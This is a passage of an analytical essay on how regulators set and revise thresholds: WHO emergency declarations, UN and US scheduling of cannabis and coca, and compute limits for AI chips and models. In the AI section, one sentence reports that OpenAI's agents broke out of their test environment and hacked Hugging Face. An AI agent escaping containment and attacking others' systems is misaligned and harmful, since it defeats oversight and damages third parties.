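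Tedros therefore made the distinction that had been missing in June 2019 during the Ebola outbreak in Congo. Mpox cases peaked within weeks of the declaration and then fell. Vaccination, changes in behaviour and growing immunity probably all contributed, so the fall is weak evidence of the declaration's effect.

Tedros ended the mpox emergency in May 2023 and declared another in August 2024, when a newer form of the virus spread from Congo to neighbouring countries. This time the committee agreed unanimously. The African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, had declared a continental emergency the day before.

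### What changed in the committees' statements

*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2025) addresses the question Mullen and colleagues asked about the 66 earlier statements. It covers 101 statements on ten events, from April 2009 to November 2023. One researcher coded every statement without fixed categories, rather than searching for the three legal criteria, and the whole team then agreed on the common themes.

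They found the same inconsistency as before. For example, the H1N1 committee never called that event extraordinary when it recommended declaring an emergency, but later ended the emergency on the grounds that H1N1 was no longer extraordinary. Explanations did not immediately improve during COVID-19. At its fourteenth meeting, the COVID-19 committee wanted to keep the emergency partly to "maintain global attention", which is not one of the criteria. It did not discuss all three criteria until May 2023, when it recommended ending the emergency.

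The clearest change came with mpox, when a committee for the first time went through all three criteria in substance and described how its members had reached their advice. At the third meeting, some members argued that the criteria were inadequate. But when the committee advised ending the emergency in 2023, it did not go through the criteria again and wrote mainly about falling case numbers and the need for long-term management.

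Statements also grew from an average of 1,020 words before COVID-19 to 2,992 afterwards, and they came to include more medical data and members' conflicts of interest. Length is weak evidence of better reasoning, since a committee can write 3,000 words without explaining its decision. The later statements also come from only a few committees, so one careful chair or secretary could account for much of the difference. The mpox statements are better evidence because they record disagreements within the committee, so outsiders can judge whether the Director-General had good grounds for overruling it.

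The researchers wanted WHO to adopt a standard interpretation of the three criteria. WHO's members amended the Regulations in June 2024 but left the criteria just as vague.

### A higher tier but no lower one

The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The United States had rejected them that July. Their main addition to the system of alerts is the "pandemic emergency", a class within the existing emergencies. CIDRAP's *WHA approves new IHR amendments, resets timeline for pandemic agreement negotiations* summarises the definition, which has four parts. The Director-General must find that a communicable disease

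1. has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
2. is exceeding those countries' health systems' capacity, or is at high risk of doing so;
3. is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
4. requires rapid, fair and stronger international action involving the whole of government and society.

All four conditions must hold, but "high risk" is enough to meet the first three, so the Director-General does not have to wait for a pandemic to begin. The definition also gives "pandemic" a legal meaning under the Regulations.

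The new tier changes little on its own, since WHO's recommendations remain voluntary. It would matter more under the separate Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests, at least half of it free. The agreement cannot open for signature until governments agree on terms for sharing samples of dangerous germs, and Health Policy Watch reported in late 2026 that they had still not done so. If the system comes into force, drug companies will have a large financial stake in one official's decision to declare a pandemic emergency, as they did over H1N1 in 2009.

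The coronavirus committee had asked for an alert level below a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* reported that a review committee concluded an intermediate alert would not fix governments' failure to act on WHO's advice. A working group nonetheless asked governments to discuss an intermediate or regional alert, according to Devex's *WHO working group proposes ways to boost health emergencies response*. The group also wanted a new acronym for these emergencies, because people sometimes pronounce PHEIC like "fake".

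The negotiators' draft of April 2024 still included the lower tier, an "early action alert" that WHO could issue about an event that fell short of an emergency, according to Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer?*. The text that governments adopted six weeks later did not include it.

Governments settled the wording in closed drafting sessions, so outsiders have to infer why they left out the lower alert. Health Policy Watch's *Praise and criticism as talks to amend international health rules near conclusion* quotes the drug industry's association, which objected that the term was vague. That can't be the whole explanation, because the association made the same objection to "pandemic emergency", which governments kept. The review committee's argument probably mattered more, and WHO already publishes notices about outbreaks that fall short of an emergency. Governments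 may also have feared that a lower alert would provoke travel bans on weaker evidence.

The review committee's objection applies equally to the higher tier, because governments that ignored the emergency declaration in January 2020 might have ignored a stronger one too. A higher tier does address the complaint that COVID-19 and a regional Ebola outbreak received the same label, but it doesn't help a committee that is unsure whether an emergency has begun.

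### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

| Event | Decision | Pandemic emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Mpox | Extended in February and June 2025, ended on 5 September 2025 | The tier was not yet in force |
| Polio | Extended through 2025 and in March 2026 | No |
| Ebola in Congo and Uganda | Declared on 17 May 2026, extended in August and November | No |

The polio emergency had lasted twelve years by May 2026. In its March advice to WHO (2026), the polio committee unanimously agreed that the emergency should continue and that it was not a pandemic emergency.

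WHO also did not declare emergencies for some deadly outbreaks. An Ebola outbreak in Congo's Kasai province killed 45 people in late 2025. In May 2026 three people died in a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, and WHO rated the global risk as low, according to UN Geneva's *Hantavirus outbreak on cruise ship not ‘another COVID’, WHO says* (2026).

The only new declaration of these two years was also the fastest. On 15 and 16 May 2026, laboratories in Uganda's capital, Kampala, confirmed Ebola in two travellers from Congo who had no apparent link to each other. Congo had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. On 17 May, Tedros declared an emergency without waiting for a committee, the first time this had happened, according to WHO (2026). The committee met two days later and agreed.

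In 2018 and 2019 the committee had refused three times to recommend an emergency over Ebola in the same part of Congo, the last time after the disease had reached Uganda. The evidence in 2026 differed in two ways. The Ugandan cases of June 2019 had all been in one family, but the two patients in Kampala were apparently unconnected, which pointed to wider spread in Congo. The cause this time was the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gave Tedros's reasons under each of the three criteria, as critics of the committees had long asked. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the official count. WHO had to correct one figure the same day, after a supposed case in Kinshasa, Congo's capital, tested negative in a confirmatory test, but its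 argument did not depend on that case.

The legal basis was less clear than the medical one. Article 12 lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider before deciding. But Tedros relied on a paragraph that applies when the affected countries agree that there is an emergency, as Congo and Uganda had. Under that paragraph, the Director-General must seek the committee's views only on what to recommend. A Director-General who acted this way against an affected country's wishes would have a much weaker legal case.

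WHO rated the risk as high in the region and low worldwide, and urged countries not to close their borders. Anderson (2026), in *WHO*, reported that the United States barred citizens of Congo and Uganda, among others, from entering. Marco Rubio, the American Secretary of State, said WHO had been "a little late" to identify the outbreak, which WHO officials thought had probably begun a couple of months earlier. The usual test was designed for a different Ebola virus and missed this one, and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to the only laboratory in Congo that could identify it. Tedros blamed the delay on the tests and the local fighting. He had an interest in doing so, but the explanation fits the facts. A quick decision by WHO could not make up for the time lost before the outbreak was identified.

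The epidemic became the largest test of the new tier so far. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records that Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, more than three times the cases of the 2018 to 2020 outbreak. Kenya and Nigeria had also reported cases, but no new ones since early November. Tedros extended the emergency on 18 November, and WHO updated its recommendations later that month. By early December, Tedros had not declared a pandemic emergency over this or any other event.

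WHO's statement of 17 May gave no reasons for withholding the higher designation. The reason may lie in the new definition, which covers only diseases that have spread widely "to and within" several countries or are at high risk of doing so. A disease that kills thousands in one country, with a few cases elsewhere, has not spread that widely. Unlike the influenza phases of 2009, the definition also includes overwhelmed hospitals and economic damage, but only for diseases that meet the condition on spread.

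## 2020 to 2026: cannabis and coca under review

Tedros ended the second mpox emergency on his own authority after about a year, but no single official can lift international controls on a drug. The 1961 Convention has covered cannabis and coca leaf from the start, although most of the research on both plants came later. Between 2018 and 2026, WHO reviewed both plants, and the United States reconsidered its own statutory controls on cannabis, which American law calls marijuana.

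### The cannabis vote of December 2020

The 1961 Convention put cannabis in both Schedule I and the stricter Schedule IV. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence first fully reviewed cannabis in 2018. It found the plant less dangerous than most other drugs in Schedule IV, such as heroin and some fentanyl variants, and concluded that some cannabis preparations showed promise as medicines. In January 2019, WHO recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV but keeping it in Schedule I, because so many people use it and some are harmed.

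The Commission on Narcotic Drugs postponed its decision twice before accepting the recommendation on 2 December 2020, by 27 votes to 25 with one abstention. The United States and most of the EU members on the Commission voted in favour, and Russia and China voted against. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have been tied and the recommendation rejected. Under the 1971 Convention, which requires 36 votes, it would have fallen nine short.

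The vote changed little in practice. The treaty requires governments to ban a Schedule IV drug outright if they think a ban is the best way to protect public health. That requirement no longer applied to cannabis, and the treaty no longer classed the plant as medically worthless. But Schedule I still limited it to medicine and science, so the legal recreational markets in Canada and Uruguay remained in breach. The Commission rejected WHO's other proposals on cannabis. It voted 43 to 6 against clarifying that the treaty does not cover preparations of cannabidiol, a non-intoxicating compound, that contain no more than 0.2% THC.

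### What the coca review found

Coca is a harder case because the leaf contains cocaine, the drug governments are worried about. According to *The World Health Organization coca review* (Jelsma, 2026), the leaf is typically 0.2% to 0.8% cocaine, and chewing it or drinking it as tea has a mild effect comparable to that of coffee. The 1961 Convention lists the leaf in Schedule I alongside cocaine and gave countries 25 years to abolish coca chewing. Bolivia, where chewing is a long-standing custom, left the treaty and rejoined in 2013 with a reservation that allows the practice on its territory.

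In June 2023 Bolivia asked WHO to review the coca leaf's place in the schedules, and Colombia endorsed the request a year later. Four teams of academics reviewed the scientific literature for more than a year. They found no evidence of "clinically meaningful public health harms" from using the leaf, and no significant potential for dependence or abuse. They thought it might have medical uses, but the evidence was preliminary. A WHO research project had reached similar conclusions about traditional use in 1995. Jelsma writes that WHO never published that study because the United States threatened to cut its funding.

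In the 1950s WHO supported control because it considered coca chewing harmful and addictive. After the review, that reason no longer held. But in October 2025 a committee of 14 experts advised WHO to keep the leaf in Schedule I for a different reason. The 1961 Convention also covers substances that can be converted into a listed drug, and WHO's guidance applies this to anything that a clandestine manufacturer could practically and profitably "transform" into one. Cocaine makers start with coca leaf, so the committee decided that the leaf qualified.

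According to WHO (2026), the committee's other reasons were that coca cultivation and the cocaine market were growing fast, and that turning leaf into cocaine is easy and profitable. The committee accepted that traditional chewing and tea do not appear to pose a significant risk to public health, and WHO said countries could go on allowing these uses under their own laws.

Governments never voted on WHO's coca leaf recommendation. WHO had recommended no change, so the leaf would have stayed under the same controls whether the Commission accepted the advice or rejected it. WHO's account says that the Commission "confirmed" the committee's conclusion, but that overstates what happened, since nobody could vote on it at the session. Bolivia and Colombia might well have lost a vote, because the United States, France and Peru had spoken against removal. But a vote would have made each government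 take a position, as the cannabis vote did in 2020.

### Objections to the coca decision

The Transnational Institute (TNI) and WOLA both wanted the coca leaf off the schedules. TNI, where Jelsma works, is a research and campaigning group in Amsterdam, and WOLA is a Washington group that works on human rights in Latin America. Jelsma and Walsh argue against the decision in *Coca review denouement*.

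They argue first that the committee misread "convertible". Governments have applied this criterion to chemicals that can be turned into a different molecule, such as thebaine, which is found in some poppies and can be made into morphine. Coca leaf already contains cocaine, and a solvent only extracts it, which WHO's own review called a "physical separation process". Governments control psilocybin and mescaline but have never scheduled the mushrooms and cacti that contain them. The committee had also not cited ease of extraction as a reason to control other plants it had reviewed, including khat and kratom. It had used the argument in 1992, but about coca itself and without a new study.

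WHO replied that the spirit of the treaty covers anything people can easily change into something dangerous, whatever the process. It said its legal department had advised the committee, as had observers from UNODC and the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors compliance with the drug treaties. WHO's reading fits the purpose of the rule, since traffickers don't care whether the process alters a molecule. Jelsma and Walsh have the stronger argument about how governments have used the rule, and WHO did not answer them with detailed legal reasoning.

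Their second, more damaging objection is that the committee warned weaker controls on the leaf could pose "an especially serious risk to public health", but did not explain which controls would weaken. Separate articles of the 1961 Convention, and a 1988 treaty on trafficking, govern coca growing and the use of the leaf to make cocaine. Jelsma and Walsh argue that these would stay in force if the leaf were removed from the schedules. Growers and exporters would still need licences, but people could use the leaf for any purpose.

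They also calculate that making a kilogram of cocaine from coca tea would take about 700,000 tea bags. The bags would cost almost $90,000 at Colombian shop prices and at least twice that in Europe, where a kilogram of cocaine sells wholesale for around $20,000. Extracting cocaine from tea bags would therefore lose money, but a trafficker would try to buy leaf in bulk. At 0.8% cocaine, even perfect extraction would need 125 kilograms of leaf for each kilogram of the drug, which a legal exporter could easily ship. The committee could have argued that some governments would be unable to police a bulk trade. That would have been a serious reason for caution, but supporting it would have required evidence about licensing, and the committee's experts specialised in subjects such as pharmacology and psychiatry.

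The choice of experts was disputed. According to Jelsma and Walsh, WHO deliberately excluded anyone from the Andean region or with prior expertise on coca, in case they had already made up their minds. It also refused to admit an observer from the UN human rights office. Excluding people with a stake in the outcome is reasonable, but UNODC and the Narcotics Control Board have a stake too, because their work depends on the existing treaties. Jelsma and Walsh also think the statements by the United States, France and Peru influenced the committee. They may be right, but the committee had made the same point about extraction 33 years earlier, so it could have reached this conclusion without pressure.

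WHO's assurance about traditional use helps people only where national law protects them, and Andean migrants in Europe still face prosecution for bringing coca home. TNI's *Coca review denouement* (2026), a statement to the Commission, suggests that governments that favour reform could use treaty reservations or make agreements among themselves. Export officials got round Russia's veto in a similar way. A panel of independent experts is also reviewing the whole UN drug control system. *Progress amidst uncertainty*, a report by IDPC, a network of drug policy groups, describes the panel's membership as balanced but predicts disputes over whether the experts can act independently.

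### Five months to list a new drug

The meeting that kept coca in Schedule I also recommended controls on three new drugs, and the Commission adopted these controls in March 2026. Two of the drugs, N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene and N-desethyl etonitazene, were nitazenes and went into Schedule I of the 1961 Convention. WHO linked them to fatal overdoses and had found reports of them in fake medicines. The third, MDMB-FUBINACA, was a synthetic cannabinoid that had caused multiple poisonings, and it went into Schedule II of the 1971 Convention. None of the three had a recognised medical use, so a mistaken listing would have done patients little harm.

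All three passed from the expert meeting to international control in five months. The coca decision went from the same meeting to the same session of the Commission, so WHO was no slower at that stage. Coca took longer overall because 28 months passed between Bolivia's request and the meeting. An old plant with a large literature needs a longer review than a drug that only traffickers sell. But coca remained under control during the review, so the delay disadvantaged Bolivia.

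The committee's next meeting was due from 19 to 22 October 2026. WHO's *49th Expert Committee on Drug Dependence documents* include full reviews of three opioids (cychlorphine, spirochlorphine and etomethazene) and two sedatives (desalkylgidazepam and ethylbromazolam). They also include preliminary reviews of etomidate, an anaesthetic, and medetomidine, a veterinary sedative. On the usual timetable the Commission would vote on any recommendations in March 2027, so no new drug had come under international control as a result of the meeting by early December 2026.

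### A new test for marijuana

American officials got further than WHO did with coca, because they changed the test. In August 2023 the health department completed the review that President Biden had requested and told the DEA that marijuana belonged in Schedule III. Under the five-part test in use since 1992, marijuana had no accepted medical use and could not leave Schedule I. The department asked two questions instead:

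1. Do licensed health workers have widespread experience of using the drug as a treatment, under state programmes that the local medical regulators recognise?
2. Is there some credible scientific support for at least one of those uses?

Marijuana passed the first part easily. More than 30,000 health workers in 43 states and other jurisdictions could recommend it to over six million registered patients. For the second part, the department found credible support for using it to treat chronic pain, loss of appetite caused by illness, and nausea from chemotherapy. It also compared marijuana's harms with those of other drugs, including heroin, cocaine and alcohol, and concluded that marijuana had a lower potential for abuse than drugs in Schedules I and II.

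On 11 April 2024 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions other federal agencies follow, supported the change. It found the five-part test too narrow for the statute's wording and concluded that a drug that passed the two-part test had an accepted medical use, even without FDA approval. The opinion also addressed the old dispute over the health department's advice, concluding that the department's scientific findings bind the DEA until formal rulemaking begins and that the DEA must still give them significant deference after that. The Marijuana Herald's *DEA Quietly Endorses New Two-Part Test for Drug Rescheduling* (2024) reported that the DEA acknowledged the new test in a footnote to a rule about synthetic opioids. In May 2024 the Justice Department formally proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III.

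### Was the test made to fit?

Opponents of rescheduling say that officials changed the test because marijuana would have failed the old one. They have good grounds for suspicion. As recently as 2016, the DEA refused to reschedule marijuana on the health department's advice that it had a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The department wrote the new test while reviewing marijuana at a president's request, and applied it to marijuana first. According to *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (The Drug Report, 2026), an FDA official who oversaw the review acknowledged at a later hearing that the agency had set the old five-part test aside. The Drug Report opposes rescheduling, but nobody seriously disputes that the test changed.

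The defence of the new test is that the old one was wrong. In the MDMA case, an appeals court ruled that a drug can have an accepted medical use without FDA approval, but the DEA then wrote a test that required much the same evidence as approval. Kreit argues that overlooked evidence from the history of the Controlled Substances Act and the law on medicines significantly undermines the DEA's definition. Kreit also thinks the health department's findings could support a schedule even lower than III.

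The evidence had changed too. State medical programmes began in 1996, four years after Bonner's order, and gave millions of patients legal access under state law. The experience that the new test counts exists mainly because states stopped following the federal designation. The test is worded generally, but few drugs other than marijuana could pass its first part, because hardly any have such state programmes.

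A test can be better law than the one it replaced and still be suspect because of when officials wrote it. The first part also has a weakness, because voters in many states approved medical marijuana in referendums, so the number of doctors who recommend it partly reflects public opinion. The second part is meant to correct for this, but "some credible scientific support" is a low bar for a medicine. It is easier to defend as a bar for leaving Schedule I, because marijuana would still be controlled under Schedule III and the FDA would still decide which products companies may sell as approved medicines.

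### A hearing for opponents only

The DEA planned a hearing on the proposal for January 2025. Supporters of rescheduling accused the agency of working with opponents of the change, and the judge halted the case shortly before witnesses were due to appear. It stayed on hold for most of the year. On 18 December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to finish moving marijuana to Schedule III "in the most expeditious manner". A president cannot reschedule a drug, as Hocking points out, but can tell the officials who have that power to use it.

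On 23 April, the Justice Department (2026) announced an order that immediately moved some marijuana to Schedule III and a new hearing to consider the rest. According to *DEA Downschedules State Medical Marijuana to Schedule III*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the order covers FDA-approved products and those sold under a state medical licence. Unlicensed crops, bulk marijuana and most extracts remain in Schedule I. Two identical buds can be in different schedules if only one grower has a licence, so a laboratory cannot tell from the plant which schedule applies.

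Officials skipped public comment by using the treaty clause that the Washington appeals court had interpreted in 1977. The government had relied on the clause then to justify strict rules, but now used it to loosen a control. It added import and export permits to satisfy the 1961 Convention. The DEA had done much the same for Epidiolex in 2018, but that was a single medicine with FDA approval. Opponents have asked an appeals court to review the order.

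A move to Schedule III is worth a lot of money to the marijuana industry, because federal tax law denies ordinary business deductions to companies that sell drugs in Schedule I or II. But the licensed companies now have to register with the DEA, which set a deadline of 29 November 2026 for some of them. Jackson (2026), in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended*, objects that the agency's rules make sense for a pharmaceutical drug and that cannabis is not one.

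The hearing began on 29 June, and DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* page has transcripts for 11 days. The DEA admitted only outside parties who opposed rescheduling, which left out the people with most reason to defend the two-part test. The restriction has some basis in law, because the right to a hearing belongs to people whom a proposal would harm. But Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard* reports that a DEA lawyer said opponents could not use the hearing to challenge the test. An appeals court will probably have to settle the matter, and without *Chevron* it need not defer to the DEA.

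### Missing procedures

On 23 September 2026 GAO published a report on how the DEA and the FDA had scheduled drugs from 2020 to 2025. The Drug Report quotes GAO's finding that the DEA had no policies or procedures for how staff should evaluate or schedule substances. FDA officials told the auditors that they had never defined "potential for abuse", the phrase the American schedules depend on, and that they relied on "professional judgment". They also described the two-part test as an "additional framework" that had not replaced other ways of showing medical use.

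That last remark seems harmless to the case for rescheduling, though The Drug Report treats it as damaging. The Justice Department's opinion does not require the new test to replace the others, and a drug can qualify by passing any one of them. The missing definition is a bigger problem, though it affects every drug the agencies have scheduled. Without written rules, an outsider cannot check whether officials judged marijuana in 2023 as they would have judged another drug.

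GAO also found that the DEA had asked for and considered the health department's evaluation of all 95 substances for which the law required one. The DEA's decision matched the department's advice in all 84 cases that had reached a final rule. This agreement alone doesn't show whether the DEA defers to the scientists or the scientists rarely resist what the DEA wants, as in the early 1970s.

The judge, Derek Julius, paused the case on 29 September at the request of three opponents. GAO had made no finding about cannabis (Hasse, 2026, *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*). Three weeks after the pause, Julius admitted the report as evidence but refused to reopen the hearing. The record already contained over 2,500 pages of testimony, according to his order, quoted in NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). By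 6 November, the final arguments had been filed, but the judge had not issued his decision (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). At the start of December 2026, recreational marijuana was still in Schedule I, and the DEA had not made its final decision.

### How long it takes to list and to delist

| Drug | Starting point | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
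| **Listing** | | | |
| MDMA, US | DEA proposal, July 1984 | Temporary Schedule I, July 1985 | 11 months |
| Fentanyl variants as a class, US | DEA notice, December 2017 | Temporary Schedule I, February 2018 | Under 6 weeks |
| Three new drugs, UN | Expert meeting, October 2025 | Listed, March 2026 | 5 months |
| **Delisting** | | | |
| Marijuana, US | Petition, 1972 | Refused; case ended in February 1994 | 22 years |
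| Two fentanyl variants, US | Temporary Schedule I, 1985 | Released, 1986 | About a year |
| Epidiolex, US | FDA approval, June 2018 | Schedule V, September 2018 | 3 months |
| Cannabis, UN | WHO recommendation, January 2019 | Out of Schedule IV, December 2020 | 22 months |
| Marijuana, US | President's request, October 2022 | Some medical products moved, April 2026; the rest undecided | 42 months so far as the first move |
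| Coca leaf, UN | Bolivia's request, June 2023 | WHO advised no change, December 2025 | 30 months |

These cases are well documented but not a random sample, and their timings start at different points. The time for the three new UN drugs excludes the months when police and laboratories were first noticing them, while the time for coca includes the whole scientific review. A precise ratio between the times for the two kinds of decision would therefore mean little. But the gap is too wide for the different starting points to explain all of it, and two of the four slow attempts ended with no change.

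Both quick removals happened without anyone having to persuade officials that an old, permanent listing had been a mistake. Epidiolex's manufacturer had already paid for years of trials, and the law gives the DEA 90 days to act once the FDA approves such a medicine. The two fentanyl variants were only under temporary control, and the DEA could not justify making it permanent.

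## 2022 to 2026: thresholds for AI chips and models

Officials took years to review cannabis, but the plant was the same in 2026 as in 1961. Officials who regulate AI have much less time, because a manufacturer can redesign a chip within weeks of a new rule, and better training methods can soon give a cheap model abilities that only an expensive one had before. The first rules for AI nonetheless relied on fixed numbers, first for chips and then for models.

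### Chips built to fit the limits

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a score of 4,800, which officials calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip could do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, which mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together.

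Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992, and its link speed was exactly 600 gigabytes per second. A month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with slower links, for Chinese customers.

| Chip | Calculation score | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under 2022 limits? | Under 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
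| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The pair of limits worked badly. The H800's computing speed was more than three times the first limit, but the chip could still be exported legally. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

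In October 2023 the bureau dropped the limit on link speed, so a calculation score of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. It also added limits on density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from linking many small chips that each fell under the score limit. Data-centre chips with a score of at least 2,400 needed a licence if their density was 1.6 or more, and those with a score of at least 1,600 needed one if it was 3.2 or more. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it met neither test.

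The revision had some effect, because the H20 was a poor chip for training models. But the H20 had faster memory than the H100, which matters more for running a finished model, and the limits did not cover memory. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. In August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue, a condition unrelated to how the Chinese military could use the chip. In January 2026 the bureau also agreed to consider applications for the much faster H200 case by case.

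The first correction took a year, compared with four years for the hacking software controls, mainly because the bureau could change its own rule without asking 40 other governments. Even so, the manufacturer knew the exact limits and could respond faster than the officials who had set them.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For a language model it is roughly

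6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and the tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which makes 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100 chips would take about a month to do 10^26.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
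|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| US export control on model weights, January 2025 | 10^26 | Rescinded in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The American control on model weights came closest to a traditional export control. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who copies them has the model. The rule would have required a licence to send most countries the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted weights that a developer had published, and also any closed model weaker than the best published one. That second exemption served the same purpose as the lower bound in the Stanford computer study, because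 withholding a model achieves little if a buyer can download a better one. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule, so it was never tested.

California and New York require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they do not restrict who can have a model. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's count of training compute includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The stricter duties apply only to "large" developers, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

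A model can exceed the compute threshold and still cause trouble that the law does not cover. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, said the governor should have signed a broader bill in 2024 instead of vetoing it.

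### The European procedure

The EU's AI Act has the most complete procedure for putting a model in a legal class. Its class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Like the test in the 1961 drug treaty, this test compares a thing with others of its kind and sets no absolute level of danger. A model could therefore leave the class because better ones appeared, even though it could still help a criminal as much as before.

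Nobody has to apply that test to begin with. The steps are as follows:

1. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in the class.
2. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.
3. The developer may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can reject the argument.
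4. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, using seven criteria that include its size, its test results and its number of users.
5. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert".
6. After six months the developer of a designated model may ask for a reassessment, but it must give new reasons.

Developers of models in the class must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

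The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has to show that the model is an exception, while the Commission has to make the case for including a model below that number. This seems a sensible use of a crude proxy, since either side can correct its errors. The Commission can also change the number by a delegated act, the procedure it used for the export list in 2025, and the law lists more efficient training as a reason to do so.

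By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not announced any designations below the threshold or any successful rebuttals, so neither way of correcting the threshold's errors had a public record of working. Companies have an obvious reason not to seek rebuttals, since they would have to argue that their new model falls well short of the best, which could hurt sales. The lack of designations could mean that no model below the threshold deserved one, or that the Commission was still new to the job.

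### Less compute for the same capability

The power to designate is meant for models like DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1. It uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the European threshold and less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's total. DeepSeek reported that the model scored as well as Llama 3.1 or better on most tests.

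One pair of models can't establish a rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated one from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They first combined the results into a single capability score, *C*, for each model. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. They estimated *k* at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To keep *C* the same, log *F* can therefore fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. Since *e*^1.77 is about 6, a developer needs roughly a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability.

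After one year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes about 1.7 × 10^25. After two years it takes 2.8 × 10^24, which is also well below the European threshold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
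| 20 times | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

The range is wide because *k* is uncertain. The three families of Meta models gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the full range ran from no gain to 50 times. The figure of 9 is based only on the models with the best training methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three lower estimates, of about three or four times a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses three times a year. It adds that buyers also get about 1.3 times as many hardware operations per dollar each year, so the price of a given capability falls faster still.

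Even the lowest of these other estimates is a serious problem for a threshold written into a statute. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the technology department's first recommendations on updating the definitions are due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, what took 10^26 operations when he signed will take about a tenth of that by the due date. The legislature would still have to pass any change the department recommends.

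The threshold does not become useless at once, because the leading models improve too. Ho and colleagues estimate that leading models gain about 0.55 points of capability a year, while models built with a fixed amount of compute gain about 0.3. So the best models under a fixed threshold become more capable every year but fall further behind the leaders. Such a threshold might still work for picking out the leaders, but it would not keep catching every model that could help someone build a weapon, because a weapon doesn't become harder to build when a better model comes out.

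### Below the line at the frontier

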